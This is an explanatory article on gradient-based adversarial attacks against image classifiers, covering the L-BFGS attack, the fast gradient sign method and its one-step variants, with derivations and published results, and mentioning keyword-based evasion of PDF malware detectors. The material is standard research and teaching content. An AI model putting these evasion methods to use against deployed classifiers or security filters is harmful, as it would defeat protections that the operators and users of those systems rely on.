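# Fast gradient-based adversarial attacks after L-BFGS: the fast gradient sign, basic iterative and Jacobian saliency map methods

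## Classifiers, input gradients and the L-BFGS attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. For example, a model may recognize the object in a photograph but label an altered copy an ostrich, even though a person sees no difference between the two images. The change to the input is called the perturbation. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and found such images with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimization algorithm that needs many steps for every image. Between late 2014 and 2016, researchers replaced this search with three methods that require less computation: the fast gradient sign method, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack and the basic iterative method. All four attacks use derivatives of values the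 network computes, taken with respect to its input.

### From pixels to a label

An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. A grey-scale image from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that researchers used to test most of the early attacks, measures 28 by 28 pixels, so it is a list of 784 brightness values. A colour image has three values per pixel. Some authors scale brightness from 0 to 1 and others from 0 to 255, so readers need to know the scale to interpret the size of a perturbation. A change of 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale equals a change of 25.5 on the 0-to-255 scale.

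The network passes this list through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result and applies a simple non-linear function. At the end comes one score per class. These scores are the logits, and they can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the total:

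p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

If the logits for classes A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the classifier predicts A.

The loss measures how badly those probabilities fit a given label. The common choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the label. In the example it is 0.41 for label A and 2.41 for label C. An attacker can drive the network away from the right answer by raising the loss for the true label, or towards a particular wrong label by lowering the loss for that label.

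### The input gradient

Training a network means changing its weights to reduce the loss on the training images. This requires the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight, which backpropagation computes by applying the chain rule from the output back to the first layer. An attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels, using the derivative of the loss with respect to the input, called the input gradient. It has one entry per pixel value, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases.

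A small network shows why this costs no more than an ordinary training gradient. Take one hidden layer, whose unit k computes δ_k = σ(Σ_j v_kj x_j + b_k), and a single output g = σ(Σ_k w_k δ_k + b), where σ is the S-shaped sigmoid function. The derivative of the output with respect to pixel i is

∂g/∂x_i = g(1 − g) Σ_k w_k δ_k(1 − δ_k) v_ki

and the derivative with respect to the weight that connects pixel i to hidden unit k is

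∂g/∂v_ki = g(1 − g) w_k δ_k(1 − δ_k) x_i.

The gradients of the loss with respect to the first-layer weights and the input share every factor except the last. Backpropagation has already computed the shared factors when it reaches the first layer, so multiplying them by the first-layer weights gives the input gradient. One run of backpropagation, called a backward pass, is therefore a natural unit for measuring the computation an attack requires.

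The formula for the pixel derivative comes from an attack that predates all of those named above. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (published in 2013, posted online in 2017), Biggio, Corona and colleagues moved an input step by step down the gradient of the classifier's score and pulled it back whenever it went beyond a set distance from the original. They used this against neural networks and support vector machines, an older family of classifiers, so gradient attacks predate the fast attacks of 2014 to 2016. Their main test was on malware in PDF files, where adding 5 to 10 keywords almost always got a malicious file past a linear support vector machine. Neural networks were harder to evade because the score was so flat around most malicious files that the descent could hardly start.

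Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace the deliberate evasion of classifiers to work on linear spam filters in 2004, and stress that the two papers of 2013 started from different premises. Biggio and colleagues, who came from computer security, limited how far the input could move and then made the classifier as confidently wrong as possible, since an attacker has little reason to stop just across the decision boundary. Szegedy and colleagues wanted to understand what deep networks had learned, so they looked for the smallest change that would alter the label, expecting it to visibly change the object or its background. The later fast gradient sign and basic iterative methods also fix the distance in advance, as Biggio and colleagues did.

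### Measuring a perturbation and describing an attacker

"Smallest" needs a measure, and researchers have mostly used three. For an image of four pixels with values scaled from 0 to 1, the perturbation (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0) has an L0 size of 2, because it changes two pixels. Its L2 size is its Euclidean length, √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. Its L∞ size is the largest change to any one pixel, 0.4.

The measures can rank the same perturbations in opposite orders. Turning a single MNIST pixel from black to white has a size of 1 under all three. Brightening all 784 pixels by 0.1 has an L0 size of 784 and an L2 size of 2.8, but an L∞ size of only 0.1. As Carlini and Wagner point out in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), none of the measures matches human perception exactly, and the choice among them has depended on the attack, with L2 used for L-BFGS, L∞ for the fast gradient sign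 method and L0 for the saliency map attack.

A targeted attack aims at a class that the attacker has chosen, such as "ostrich"; an untargeted attack counts any wrong class as a success. Carlini and Wagner treat the untargeted kind as a shortcut for running a targeted attack against every wrong class and keeping the closest result. (Biggio and Roli use other words for this, "error-specific" and "error-generic", and keep "targeted" for attacks on particular samples.)

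In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's architecture and weights and can compute its gradients. A black-box attacker has no access to the weights. According to the attack taxonomy from NIST (2025), the US standards agency, such an attacker can either query the model and work from the labels or scores it returns, or build the adversarial example on a different model and hope that it also fools the target. Biggio and Roli caution that even a "black-box" attacker of an image classifier knows that the inputs are pixels and has a fair idea of what kind of pictures the model was trained on.

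### The optimization problem

Szegedy and colleagues set up a white-box, targeted attack. Given an image x, a classifier f and a target label l that differs from the label f already assigns, they sought the perturbation r that solves

minimize ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every entry of x + r between 0 and 1.

The limits on the entries keep the result a valid image. The trouble lies in the condition on the label. A label stays constant over a whole region and then jumps, so it has no slope that an optimizer could follow. They therefore dropped the condition and put the loss in its place:

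minimize c|r| + loss(x + r, l), with every entry of x + r between 0 and 1.

The loss term is small when the network gives the target label a high probability, and the constant c sets how heavily the size of the perturbation is penalized. If c is very large, leaving the image unchanged minimizes the objective, and the attack fails. If c is close to zero, the size of the perturbation hardly matters, and the optimizer keeps raising the target's probability long after the label has changed. The smallest successful perturbation comes from the largest c at which the attack still succeeds. No formula gives this value, so the attack has to search for it by solving the whole optimization problem again for each value it tries.

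In Szegedy and colleagues' formulation, c multiplies |r|, so a smaller c permits a larger perturbation. The search should therefore find the largest c that still succeeds, although they describe it as a search for the minimum. *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* (Tabacof and Valle, 2015) re-implements the attack with the constant multiplying the loss instead, which makes the lowest working value the best. The search starts from a tiny constant and doubles it until the attack succeeds. It then bisects, testing the midpoint between a value that fails and one that works, until the gap is negligible.

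Even with a perfect search over c, the answer is only approximate. The penalty form would give the exact minimum if the loss were convex, because every local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum. The loss is convex in the pixels for a linear softmax classifier with a fixed target, but generally not for a network with hidden layers. (Tabacof and Valle show that the untargeted problem is non-convex even for a linear model.) A non-convex loss can have many local minima, and the descent may end in one while a closer adversarial image exists near another. The attack does find an adversarial example at the distance it reports, so each reported "minimum" is an upper bound on the true one.

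### What L-BFGS does, and why it is slow

The simplest way to minimize a function is to step repeatedly against its gradient. This is the direction of steepest descent, but the gradient doesn't indicate how far to go, and in a long narrow valley the steps zigzag from wall to wall. Curvature, the rate at which the slope changes, helps with both problems. Suppose the slope along some line is −4 at one point and −2 one unit further on. The slope is rising by 2 per unit, so it should reach zero, at the bottom of the valley, after one more unit.

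With many variables, the curvature is a matrix with a row and a column for each variable. For MNIST the matrix is 784 × 784, or about 615,000 entries. OverFeat, the larger network that Tabacof and Valle attacked, has 146,523 input values, so its matrix would have more than 21 billion entries. The BFGS method, named after Broyden, Fletcher, Goldfarb and Shanno, estimates this matrix from differences between successive gradients, as in the one-line example. L-BFGS is the limited-memory version. Liu and Nocedal's *On the Limited Memory BFGS Method for Large Scale Optimization* describes how it stores only the most recent steps, each with the change in gradient it produced, and deletes the oldest pair to make room for a new one. L-BFGS computes the next direction from the stored pairs without ever writing out the matrix, then tries a full step and adjusts the length if the function has not fallen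 enough. A variant called L-BFGS-B keeps each variable within fixed limits, as valid pixel values require.

L-BFGS was a reasonable choice. Tabacof and Valle note that an attack optimizes only the image's pixel values, which are far fewer than the weights of a large network, so a method that uses curvature is practical and converges in fewer steps than plain descent. The attack still requires a lot of computation, because each iteration needs at least one backward pass to compute the gradient of the loss, and the search over c repeats the optimization for each value. Tabacof and Valle stored 15 pairs and allowed up to 150 iterations for each value of c. To save time, they started each run from the best perturbation found so far. The *attacks module* in CleverHans, an open-source attack library, by default tries 5 values of c with up to 1,000 iterations each, so a single image can require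 5,000 backward passes or more. SciPy's general-purpose *minimize(method='L-BFGS-B')* has a default limit of 15,000 iterations per run.

These are ceilings, and an optimizer that converges early stops well short of them. One round of ordinary training on the 60,000 MNIST images takes 60,000 backward passes, counting one per image, while attacking each image once at the CleverHans ceiling would take 300 million. The attack is still practical for a researcher who wants a few dozen adversarial images. But training on adversarial examples requires new ones as the weights change, and generating them this way takes too much computation. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave this as the reason such training had not been practical.

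### What the attack found

Szegedy and colleagues tested the attack on several small MNIST models, on AlexNet (the network that won the 2012 competition on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs) and on QuocNet, a network with about a billion weights trained on unlabelled YouTube images. For every network and every sample they tried, they found an adversarial example that was hard to tell from the original by eye.

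For MNIST, "Intriguing properties of neural networks" reports the average distortion needed to reduce a model's accuracy on its training images to zero. Distortion here is the root mean square of the pixel changes on a 0-to-1 scale, which equals the L2 size divided by the square root of the number of pixels. MNIST images have 784 pixels, and the square root of 784 is 28, so multiplying the distortion by 28 gives the L2 size.

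| MNIST model | Test error | Average minimum distortion | L2 size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear softmax, weight decay 0.0001 | 7.4% | 0.062 | 1.7 |
| Linear softmax, weight decay 0.01 | 9.4% | 0.10 | 2.8 |
| Linear softmax, weight decay 1 | 20% | 0.14 | 3.9 |
| Sigmoid network, two hidden layers of 100 | 1.64% | 0.058 | 1.6 |
| Sigmoid network, two hidden layers of 200 | 1.54% | 0.065 | 1.8 |
| Autoencoder features with softmax | 1.9% | 0.086 | 2.4 |

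Weight decay is a penalty on large weights during training. Among the linear models, a heavier penalty meant that the attack needed larger perturbations, but the most resistant model misclassified one test digit in five. The two sigmoid networks were far more accurate, yet smaller perturbations were enough to fool them than for almost any other model in the table. Good accuracy on ordinary test images evidently gave no protection. The attack also worked on the linear models, which have no hidden layers, so depth was not the cause of the vulnerability.

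On AlexNet the average distortion over 64 images was 0.006508, or about 1.7 brightness levels out of 255. The published examples were chosen at random, and their differences had to be magnified tenfold to be visible. AlexNet classified all the altered pictures as "ostrich". The average distortion is roughly nine times smaller than the lowest MNIST value, but much of that gap comes from image size. AlexNet reads about 150,000 values per image, so a root mean square of 0.0065 amounts to an L2 size of about 2.5, well within the MNIST range. The perturbation is no smaller in total than on MNIST, but it is invisible because it is spread over more values.

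A comparison with random noise shows that not just any disturbance of this size would fool the networks. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, larger than the adversarial distortion for either sigmoid network, caused no errors on those two networks' training images. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 caused error rates of 5% and 4.3%. In another comparison, noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable to a person, but the classifier still got 51% of them right.

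Szegedy and colleagues took this to mean that adversarial examples occupy low-probability "pockets" around ordinary images, which random sampling rarely hits but optimization finds easily. As a possible explanation, they suggested that the pockets might resemble the rational numbers among the reals, which make up a negligible proportion of the whole but lie close to every point. They admitted that they did not know how often adversarial examples occur.

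The noise results do not really show that the pockets are small. Random noise is spread across all directions. In 784 dimensions, noise with a standard deviation of 1 has a total length of about 28 but typically moves the image only about 1 along any particular line, less than the 1.6 to 1.8 that the attack needed against the sigmoid networks. Random sampling would therefore miss a large region that lies in one specific direction, just as it would miss a tiny pocket.

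Tabacof and Valle started from adversarial images to test whether they are isolated points. They made 125 adversarial images for each of three classifiers, two on MNIST and one on ImageNet, and added random noise to each image 100 times. If the images were isolated points, a little noise should have restored the correct label. Escaping the adversarial regions completely took noise considerably stronger than the perturbation that had produced the images, especially on ImageNet. The regions around the original images were even more stable, so adversarial regions differ somewhat from ordinary ones, and the results varied considerably from image to image. But the experiment contradicts the comparison with the rational numbers, because adversarial images have adversarial neighbours. An attacker who can find the right direction therefore doesn't need an exact perturbation.

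## The fast gradient sign method

A single input gradient already supplies a direction that works for most images. In December 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into an attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It changes every pixel by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of that pixel's entry in the gradient:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇J)

Here J is the loss for the true label, ∇J is the input gradient at the original image x, and ε is the budget, the largest change the attacker allows to any pixel. The sign function returns +1 for a positive entry, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero.

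### Deriving the formula

Call the perturbation η. The attacker wants J(x + η) to be as large as possible while every entry of η stays between −ε and ε. These limits define a box around x with sides of length 2ε. The loss of a deep network is a complicated curved function, and no formula gives its highest point in the box. The derivation therefore replaces the loss with its tangent at x:

J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + Σ_i g_i η_i

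where g_i is the gradient's entry for pixel i. For an image of two pixels, the loss is a curved surface, and the tangent is the flat plane that touches it at x.

In the linear approximation, each pixel contributes its own term g_i η_i, and the limit on one pixel doesn't depend on changes to the others, so each term can be maximized separately. Because the term is linear in η_i, it is largest at one of the limits, +ε if g_i is positive and −ε if g_i is negative. Every pixel with a non-zero gradient therefore moves by the full ε, whether its gradient entry is 5 or 0.00005. Each term then equals ε|g_i|, so the predicted rise in the loss is ε Σ_i |g_i|.

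The tangent approximation improves quickly as the box shrinks. *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) proves that the loss after a sign step differs from the true maximum in the box by an error of order ε², so halving a small ε cuts the error to roughly a quarter. The proof doesn't establish how small ε must be for a particular network, which depends on how sharply its loss curves.

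Some pixels can't move by the full ε without leaving the valid range. A black MNIST pixel, for example, has the value 0 and can't become −0.25. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2016) describes an option to clip such values back into the valid range. Clipped pixels move by less than ε, but the resulting image still maximizes the linear approximation of the loss among the valid images within ε, because each pixel is at the end of its shortened interval where that approximation is higher.

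The same argument gives the best step under other measures of size. Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, solved the tangent problem for a limit on any L_p size:

η_i = ε · sign(g_i) · (|g_i| / ‖g‖_q)^(1/(p−1)), where 1/p + 1/q = 1

As p goes to infinity, the exponent goes to 0, the bracket becomes 1 and only the sign remains. With p = 2, the formula gives the gradient itself, rescaled to length ε. As p approaches 1, the whole perturbation falls on the pixel with the largest gradient. FGSM therefore uses the sign because it measures perturbations by their L∞ size.

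### One backward pass and a different question

The gradient is the only part of the formula that takes much computation. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), computing it takes one forward and one backward pass per image, while L-BFGS can take thousands. Attacking every training image once therefore takes as many backward passes as one epoch of ordinary training. Lyu and colleagues estimate that adding such perturbations during training roughly doubles the training time in a simple implementation.

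Much of this saving comes from changing the problem. Instead of looking for the smallest change that works, as L-BFGS does, Goodfellow and colleagues fixed the size of the change and looked for the one that does the most damage:

maximize J(x + η) subject to ‖η‖∞ ≤ ε

FGSM fixes the perturbation size ε in advance, so it does not need to search for a constant c as L-BFGS does. Its results are reported as the share of images that a model misclassifies at a given ε, rather than as a distance for each image.

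FGSM doesn't check the label, so it returns an image whether or not the class has changed. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio therefore call its output a "candidate" adversarial image in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016). A failed attempt doesn't prove that the box contains no adversarial examples, since another point in it may have a higher loss. The error rate under FGSM is therefore a lower bound on the error rate under the best possible attack of that size. Like the distances from L-BFGS, this error rate can make a model look more robust than it is.

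### A classifier with four inputs

Take a two-class linear classifier with weights (2, −1, 3, −2) that gives some image of the positive class a logit of +1. The sigmoid function turns this into a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.73. The loss rises as the logit falls, so its gradient has the opposite signs to the weights: (−1, +1, −1, +1). With ε = 0.25, the perturbation is (−0.25, +0.25, −0.25, +0.25), and the logit changes by

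2(−0.25) − 1(0.25) + 3(−0.25) − 2(0.25) = −2.

The logit falls by 0.25 × 8 = 2, where 8 is the sum of the weights' absolute values. This takes it from +1 to −1 and lowers the probability from 0.73 to 0.27, so the classifier switches to the other class.

The perturbation has a Euclidean length of √(4 × 0.25²) = 0.5. A step of the same length directly against the weights lowers the logit slightly more, by 0.5 × √18 = 2.12. It changes the inputs by about (−0.24, +0.12, −0.35, +0.24), so the third input moves by more than the 0.25 that the L∞ limit allows. Shrinking the whole step until the third input fits reduces the fall in the logit to 1.5. The sign step is optimal under an L∞ limit but slightly worse than the gradient step under an L2 limit.

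For this classifier, FGSM finds the exact point in the box with the highest loss, even though the loss is a curved function of the inputs. The logit is linear and the loss always rises as the logit falls, so the point with the lowest logit also has the highest loss. The same holds for any logistic regression model. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM with ε = 0.25, on pixels from 0 to 1, raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. No other attack that changes each pixel by at most 0.25 could raise it further. The attack adds one fixed pattern to every 3 and its negative to every 7, because the signs depend only on the weights and the label. Goodfellow and colleagues remark that a person would not readily connect this pattern with the difference between the two digits.

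Even for a linear model, FGSM is generally no longer exact with more than two classes. Each wrong class has its own best perturbation, and linearizing the loss at x combines these perturbations instead of selecting the most damaging one.

### Results on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and one panda

Goodfellow and colleagues also attacked classifiers for all ten digits and for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Two of their models were maxout networks, in which each hidden unit outputs the largest of several linear functions.

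| Data | Classifier | ε | Error under FGSM | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Shallow softmax | 0.25 (pixels from 0 to 1) | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| MNIST | Maxout network | 0.25 (pixels from 0 to 1) | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional maxout network | 0.1 (preprocessed pixels, standard deviation about 0.5) | 87.15% | 96.6% |

Maxout networks of this kind misclassify about 1% of ordinary MNIST digits, but under attack the network was nearly always wrong, with high confidence. Combining networks barely helped, as an ensemble of twelve maxout networks still misclassified 91.1% of the digits when the attack used the gradient of the whole ensemble.

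The MNIST budget lets each pixel shift by up to a quarter of the full range, so the perturbation's L2 size can reach 0.25 × 28 = 7, about four times what L-BFGS needed on average against the two sigmoid networks. Goodfellow and colleagues defend this large budget by noting that MNIST pixels are essentially either ink or blank. After the attack, a blank pixel is at most 0.25 and a fully inked one at least 0.75, so rounding each pixel to 0 or 1 would restore the digit. People read the altered digits easily, and it is reasonable to expect a classifier to do the same. However, the perturbations are visible, unlike the L-BFGS ones on AlexNet.

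Preprocessing changed the scale of the CIFAR-10 pixel values, so ε doesn't correspond directly to brightness levels. An ε of 0.1 is about a fifth of the standard deviation of the preprocessed values.

The best-known FGSM image has a far smaller budget. GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After a sign step with ε = 0.007, it labelled the picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. On GoogLeNet's input scale, 0.007 corresponds to about one of the 255 brightness steps in an 8-bit image.

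Goodfellow later explained in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* that the perturbation changed the 32-bit numbers the network receives but was too small to alter the 8-bit picture in the publication. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) likewise notes that a standard 8-bit PNG file can't store it. An attacker who could submit only ordinary image files would have lost the perturbation. At a larger budget of ε = 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale, Carlini and Wagner report that rounding to whole brightness levels rarely affects FGSM's success.

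### Why a larger budget barely helps on ImageNet

Kurakin and colleagues measured how often FGSM succeeds on large photographs, using Inception v3, a later ImageNet classifier. Under attack, the model's top-1 error rate (the share of images for which its first choice is wrong) was about 63% to 69% for ε from 2 to 32 on the 0-to-255 scale. With standard training, its error on unaltered images was about 22%, so FGSM added about 41 to 47 percentage points.

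That range is surprisingly narrow, given that ε grows sixteenfold across it. In another of their tests, the model classified 76.8% of unaltered images correctly. Changing pixels by two levels (ε = 2) caused most of the loss in accuracy, reducing it to 40.7%, and at ε = 16 it was still 36.7%.

Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2017) studied attacks below that point in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples*. On ImageNet models, the error that FGSM adds grows almost in proportion to ε until ε is about 0.2 (a fifth of one brightness level), where the added error reaches 10% to 25%. They explain that a classifier's two highest logits are nearly tied for many images, so a tiny step is enough to reverse their order, and a step twice as long reverses it for about twice as many images. In more than 95% of successful FGSM attacks with ε below 50, the class originally ranked second was the first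 to overtake the top class.

Once these near ties run out, the remaining images need a larger change in the logits. A longer step would provide it if the loss kept rising at the rate the tangent predicts, but the gradient gives the slope only at the original image, and the attack continues in the same direction after the slope has changed. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) attribute FGSM's limited power to this breakdown of the linear assumption. In their tests, FGSM fooled the four normally trained ImageNet models on only 55% to 73% of images, even with full access to the weights.

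A longer step can even undo a success. When Kurakin and colleagues used a one-step attack aimed at the least likely class, Inception v3's accuracy rose from 27.2% at ε = 8 to 29.5% at ε = 16, so some images that the shorter step had fooled must have returned to the correct label. Carlini and Wagner's results suggest that this is common. When they searched for the smallest ε that worked on each image, the untargeted attack succeeded on all 1,000 of their ImageNet test images, at an average of 0.004 on the 0-to-1 scale, or about one brightness level. If nearly every image has an adversarial example that close, the many correct answers at ε = 16 probably come from steps that passed through a wrong class and back into the correct one. The basic iterative method can change direction because it recomputes the gradient along the way.

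Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, found that accuracy on fast gradient sign images stayed roughly level up to ε = 32 and then fell slowly to almost zero at ε = 128. By that point the noise had made the images unrecognizable to people too, so these errors are not evidence of adversarial examples in the usual sense.

Newer architectures show a similar flattening. *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (2025) tests FGSM on a CIFAR-10 vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. FGSM cut its accuracy from about 97% to 22.6% at ε = 8/255 on the 0-to-1 scale. A budget eight times larger, 64/255, reduced accuracy only to 12.7%, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. The attack changed all 150,528 input values, as the derivation implies.

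### One-step variants

Keeping the single backward pass but changing the loss, the label or the scaling gives a family of related attacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* describes the main ones, with y for the true label:

| Variant | Formula | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| L2-normalized gradient | x + ε ∇J(x, y) / ‖∇J(x, y)‖₂ | Do the most damage for a given Euclidean length |
| Predicted label | x + ε sign(∇J(x, y_pred)) | Attack without knowing the true label |
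| Random target | x − ε sign(∇J(x, y_rand)) | Push the image towards a randomly chosen class |
| Least-likely target | x − ε sign(∇J(x, y_LL)) | Push the image towards the class that the model ranks last |

The L2 version is the step against the weights from the four-input example. It keeps the relative sizes of the gradient's entries, so a few sensitive pixels can change a lot while others hardly change. Its ε is the total length of the step rather than a per-pixel limit, so the same ε allows very different changes in the two formulas. On an image with 150,528 values, an L2 step of length 16 changes a typical pixel by only 16/√150,528, or about 0.04. Another variant divides the gradient by its largest entry instead of its length. This keeps every pixel within the L∞ limit, but only one pixel (or a few that tie) changes by the full amount, as in the shrunken step that lowered the example's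 logit by 1.5.

Replacing the true label with the predicted one makes no difference when the model classifies the image correctly. When the model is wrong, ordinary FGSM pushes the image further from the true class, while the predicted-label version pushes it away from the wrong predicted class and may correct the error. The advantage of using the predicted label is that the perturbation carries no information about the true label, which matters when a model trains on such images.

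The two targeted formulas have a minus sign because they lower the loss for the target. Their purpose is clearest on ImageNet, where many of the thousand classes are similar. Kurakin and colleagues point out in their work on physical images that an attack that only has to avoid the true class may just change the label from one breed of sled dog to another. The least likely class is usually very different from the true one, so an attack that reaches it causes a more serious mistake, such as labelling a dog as an airplane.

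A single step rarely reaches the target class. Even when Carlini and Wagner searched over ε separately for each image, the step reached a random target on ImageNet only 2% of the time and never reached the least likely class. It still causes many other errors. Under the one-step attack toward the least likely class, Inception v3's accuracy was 27% to 31% for ε from 2 to 16, compared with 37% to 41% under FGSM on a slightly less accurate copy of the model.

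At very small budgets the order reverses, and FGSM causes more errors than the least-likely step. Cubuk and colleagues found that the error from the least-likely step grows roughly with the square of ε, so halving a small budget leaves about a quarter of the errors, compared with about half for FGSM. The derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits may explain this. For cross-entropy, the derivative for each class is its probability, minus 1 if that class is the label. Suppose the probabilities for classes A, B and C are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and A is correct. FGSM then favours pixel changes that lower A's logit, with weight 0.33, and raise those of B and C, with weights 0.24 and 0.09, so B gets most of the upward push. A step towards C gives C a weight of +0.91 but B a weight of −0.24, so it favours changes that lower the logit of the class closest to overtaking A.

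Some versions of the method don't need a label. Kurakin and colleagues also tried a step that maximizes the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which makes the model less certain of every class. *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile* (2025) applies the sign step to vision-language models' image encoders, which turn a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. Its loss is the squared distance between the embeddings of the original and altered images, so the attack doesn't need classes.

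As printed, however, that algorithm starts from a perturbation of zero, where the two embeddings are identical. The distance between them is at its minimum and its gradient is zero, so the sign step has no direction. Starting from a small random perturbation would solve this. Attacks on ordinary classifiers also use random starts. *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (2026) includes tests with both plain FGSM at ε = 8/255, on the 0-to-1 scale, and a one-step version that starts at a random point.

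## Does linearity explain why one step is enough?

A one-step attack treats the loss as linear around the original image. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this works because neural networks behave almost linearly, and they also named that linearity as the main reason adversarial examples exist. The fact that one step is often enough does not establish that linearity causes the vulnerability. That claim needs separate evidence, because a perfectly linear classifier can be hard to fool.

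### Many small changes that add up

The argument starts with a single linear unit, which multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds up the products. A sign step shifts the unit's output by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If m is the mean absolute weight, this equals

ε · m · n

In the four-input classifier above, ε was 0.25, m was 2 and n was 4, so the logit fell by ε · m · n = 2. Adding inputs leaves the L∞ size of the perturbation at ε but increases the shift. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If the weights are all about equally large, random signs typically shift the output by only ε · m · √n, which for a 784-pixel MNIST image is 28 times less than the shift from the gradient sign.

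This numerical comparison uses ε = 1/255, which is one brightness level on the 0-to-1 scale, and m = 0.05 for MNIST's 784 inputs. Inception v3 takes 299 × 299 pixels in three colours as input, or 268,203 values.

| Inputs | Shift if m stays at 0.05 | Shift if m shrinks in proportion to 1/√n |
|---|---|---|
| 784 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 268,203 | 52.6 | 2.8 |

If m stays the same, the shift grows 342-fold, in proportion to the number of inputs. But Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) point out in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that networks are usually initialized with weights whose variance is inversely proportional to the number of inputs, which keeps a unit's output about the same size however many inputs it has. The mean weight for the larger image is then about 0.0027, and the shift grows only 18.5-fold, the square root of 342. This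 is still a large effect for a change of one brightness level, because the unit's ordinary output has not grown. They prove that the same square-root growth holds for most standard architectures at initialization.

Goodfellow and colleagues extend the argument to deep networks by observing that engineers deliberately make them nearly linear so that they are easier to train. A rectified linear unit (ReLU), for example, passes positive inputs through unchanged and outputs zero for the rest. Even sigmoid networks operate mostly in the middle of the S-curve, where it is almost straight.

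### Evidence from maxout, softmax and RBF networks

Goodfellow and colleagues varied ε over a wide range for one MNIST image of a 4 and plotted a maxout network's ten logits. The logits followed straight segments joined at kinks, and the wrong answers stayed stable over a wide range of ε. The segments are weak evidence for the linear explanation because maxout units are built from linear pieces, which makes the logits piecewise linear along every line, including random ones. The explanation depends on how far the slope at the original image continues, which can't be established from one image. On ImageNet, longer steps sometimes restore the correct classification.

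They also tested a network that isn't built from linear units. A radial basis function (RBF) network responds to an input's distance from a template μ:

p(y = 1 | x) = exp((x − μ)ᵀ β (x − μ))

Here β is negative, so the probability falls as the input moves away from the template. An FGSM step of 0.25 on all 784 pixels has a squared length of 49. If β lowers the exponent by 0.1 per unit of squared distance, the probability for an image that starts at the template drops from 1 to exp(−4.9), or 0.7%. By contrast, a linear unit's output keeps growing as the input moves in the direction of its weights, however far the input is from any training image.

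FGSM with ε = 0.25 made a shallow RBF network misclassify 55.4% of MNIST digits, but the network's average confidence on those mistakes was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. The shallow softmax classifier's average confidence on the adversarial digits it misclassified was 79.3%. When given pure Gaussian noise, the maxout network assigned some digit a probability above 50% for 98.35% of the images, softmax regression did so for 59.8%, and the RBF network never did.

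These results support the idea that linear extrapolation makes models overconfident, though the gap between 1.2% and 79.3% exaggerates the effect. Softmax probabilities for ten classes add up to 1, so the highest is at least 10%, whereas all of an RBF network's outputs can be close to zero. When Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the maxout network's softmax layer with independent outputs, its error rate on noise fell from 98.35% to 68%. The RBF network still misclassified more than half of the attacked digits, and RBF units generalize poorly. Goodfellow and colleagues also tried deeper models, but every one that was quadratic enough to resist attack had a high error rate even on its training data.

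If deep networks resemble a linear classifier, they should make the same mistakes as one. Goodfellow and colleagues tested the softmax classifier and the RBF network on adversarial examples that had fooled the maxout network. The softmax classifier predicted the maxout network's wrong class 54.6% of the time and the RBF network 16.0%, but this gap mostly reflects the two models' different error rates. On the images that each model misclassified, the rates were 84.6% for softmax and 54.3% for RBF.

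Uniform guessing among the nine wrong classes would give 11% agreement, so 84.6% is high, but 54.3% is also high for a model with such a different design. Some of the agreement probably comes from the digits themselves, since a distorted 4 looks more like a 9 than a 0 to almost any classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues instead took the RBF network's similar rate of agreement with softmax as a sign that the network behaves partly linearly. The 30-point difference between the models supports their hypothesis better than the 84.6% alone. They concede that the hypothesis doesn't explain every shared mistake.

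### Broad regions instead of pockets

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the networks are too linear, nearly the reverse of Szegedy and colleagues' suggestion that extreme non-linearity creates pockets of wrong answers. If so, a perturbation only has to point partly along the loss gradient and be long enough, so adversarial examples fill broad regions. Pockets would make it hard to explain why separately trained models often agree on the wrong class.

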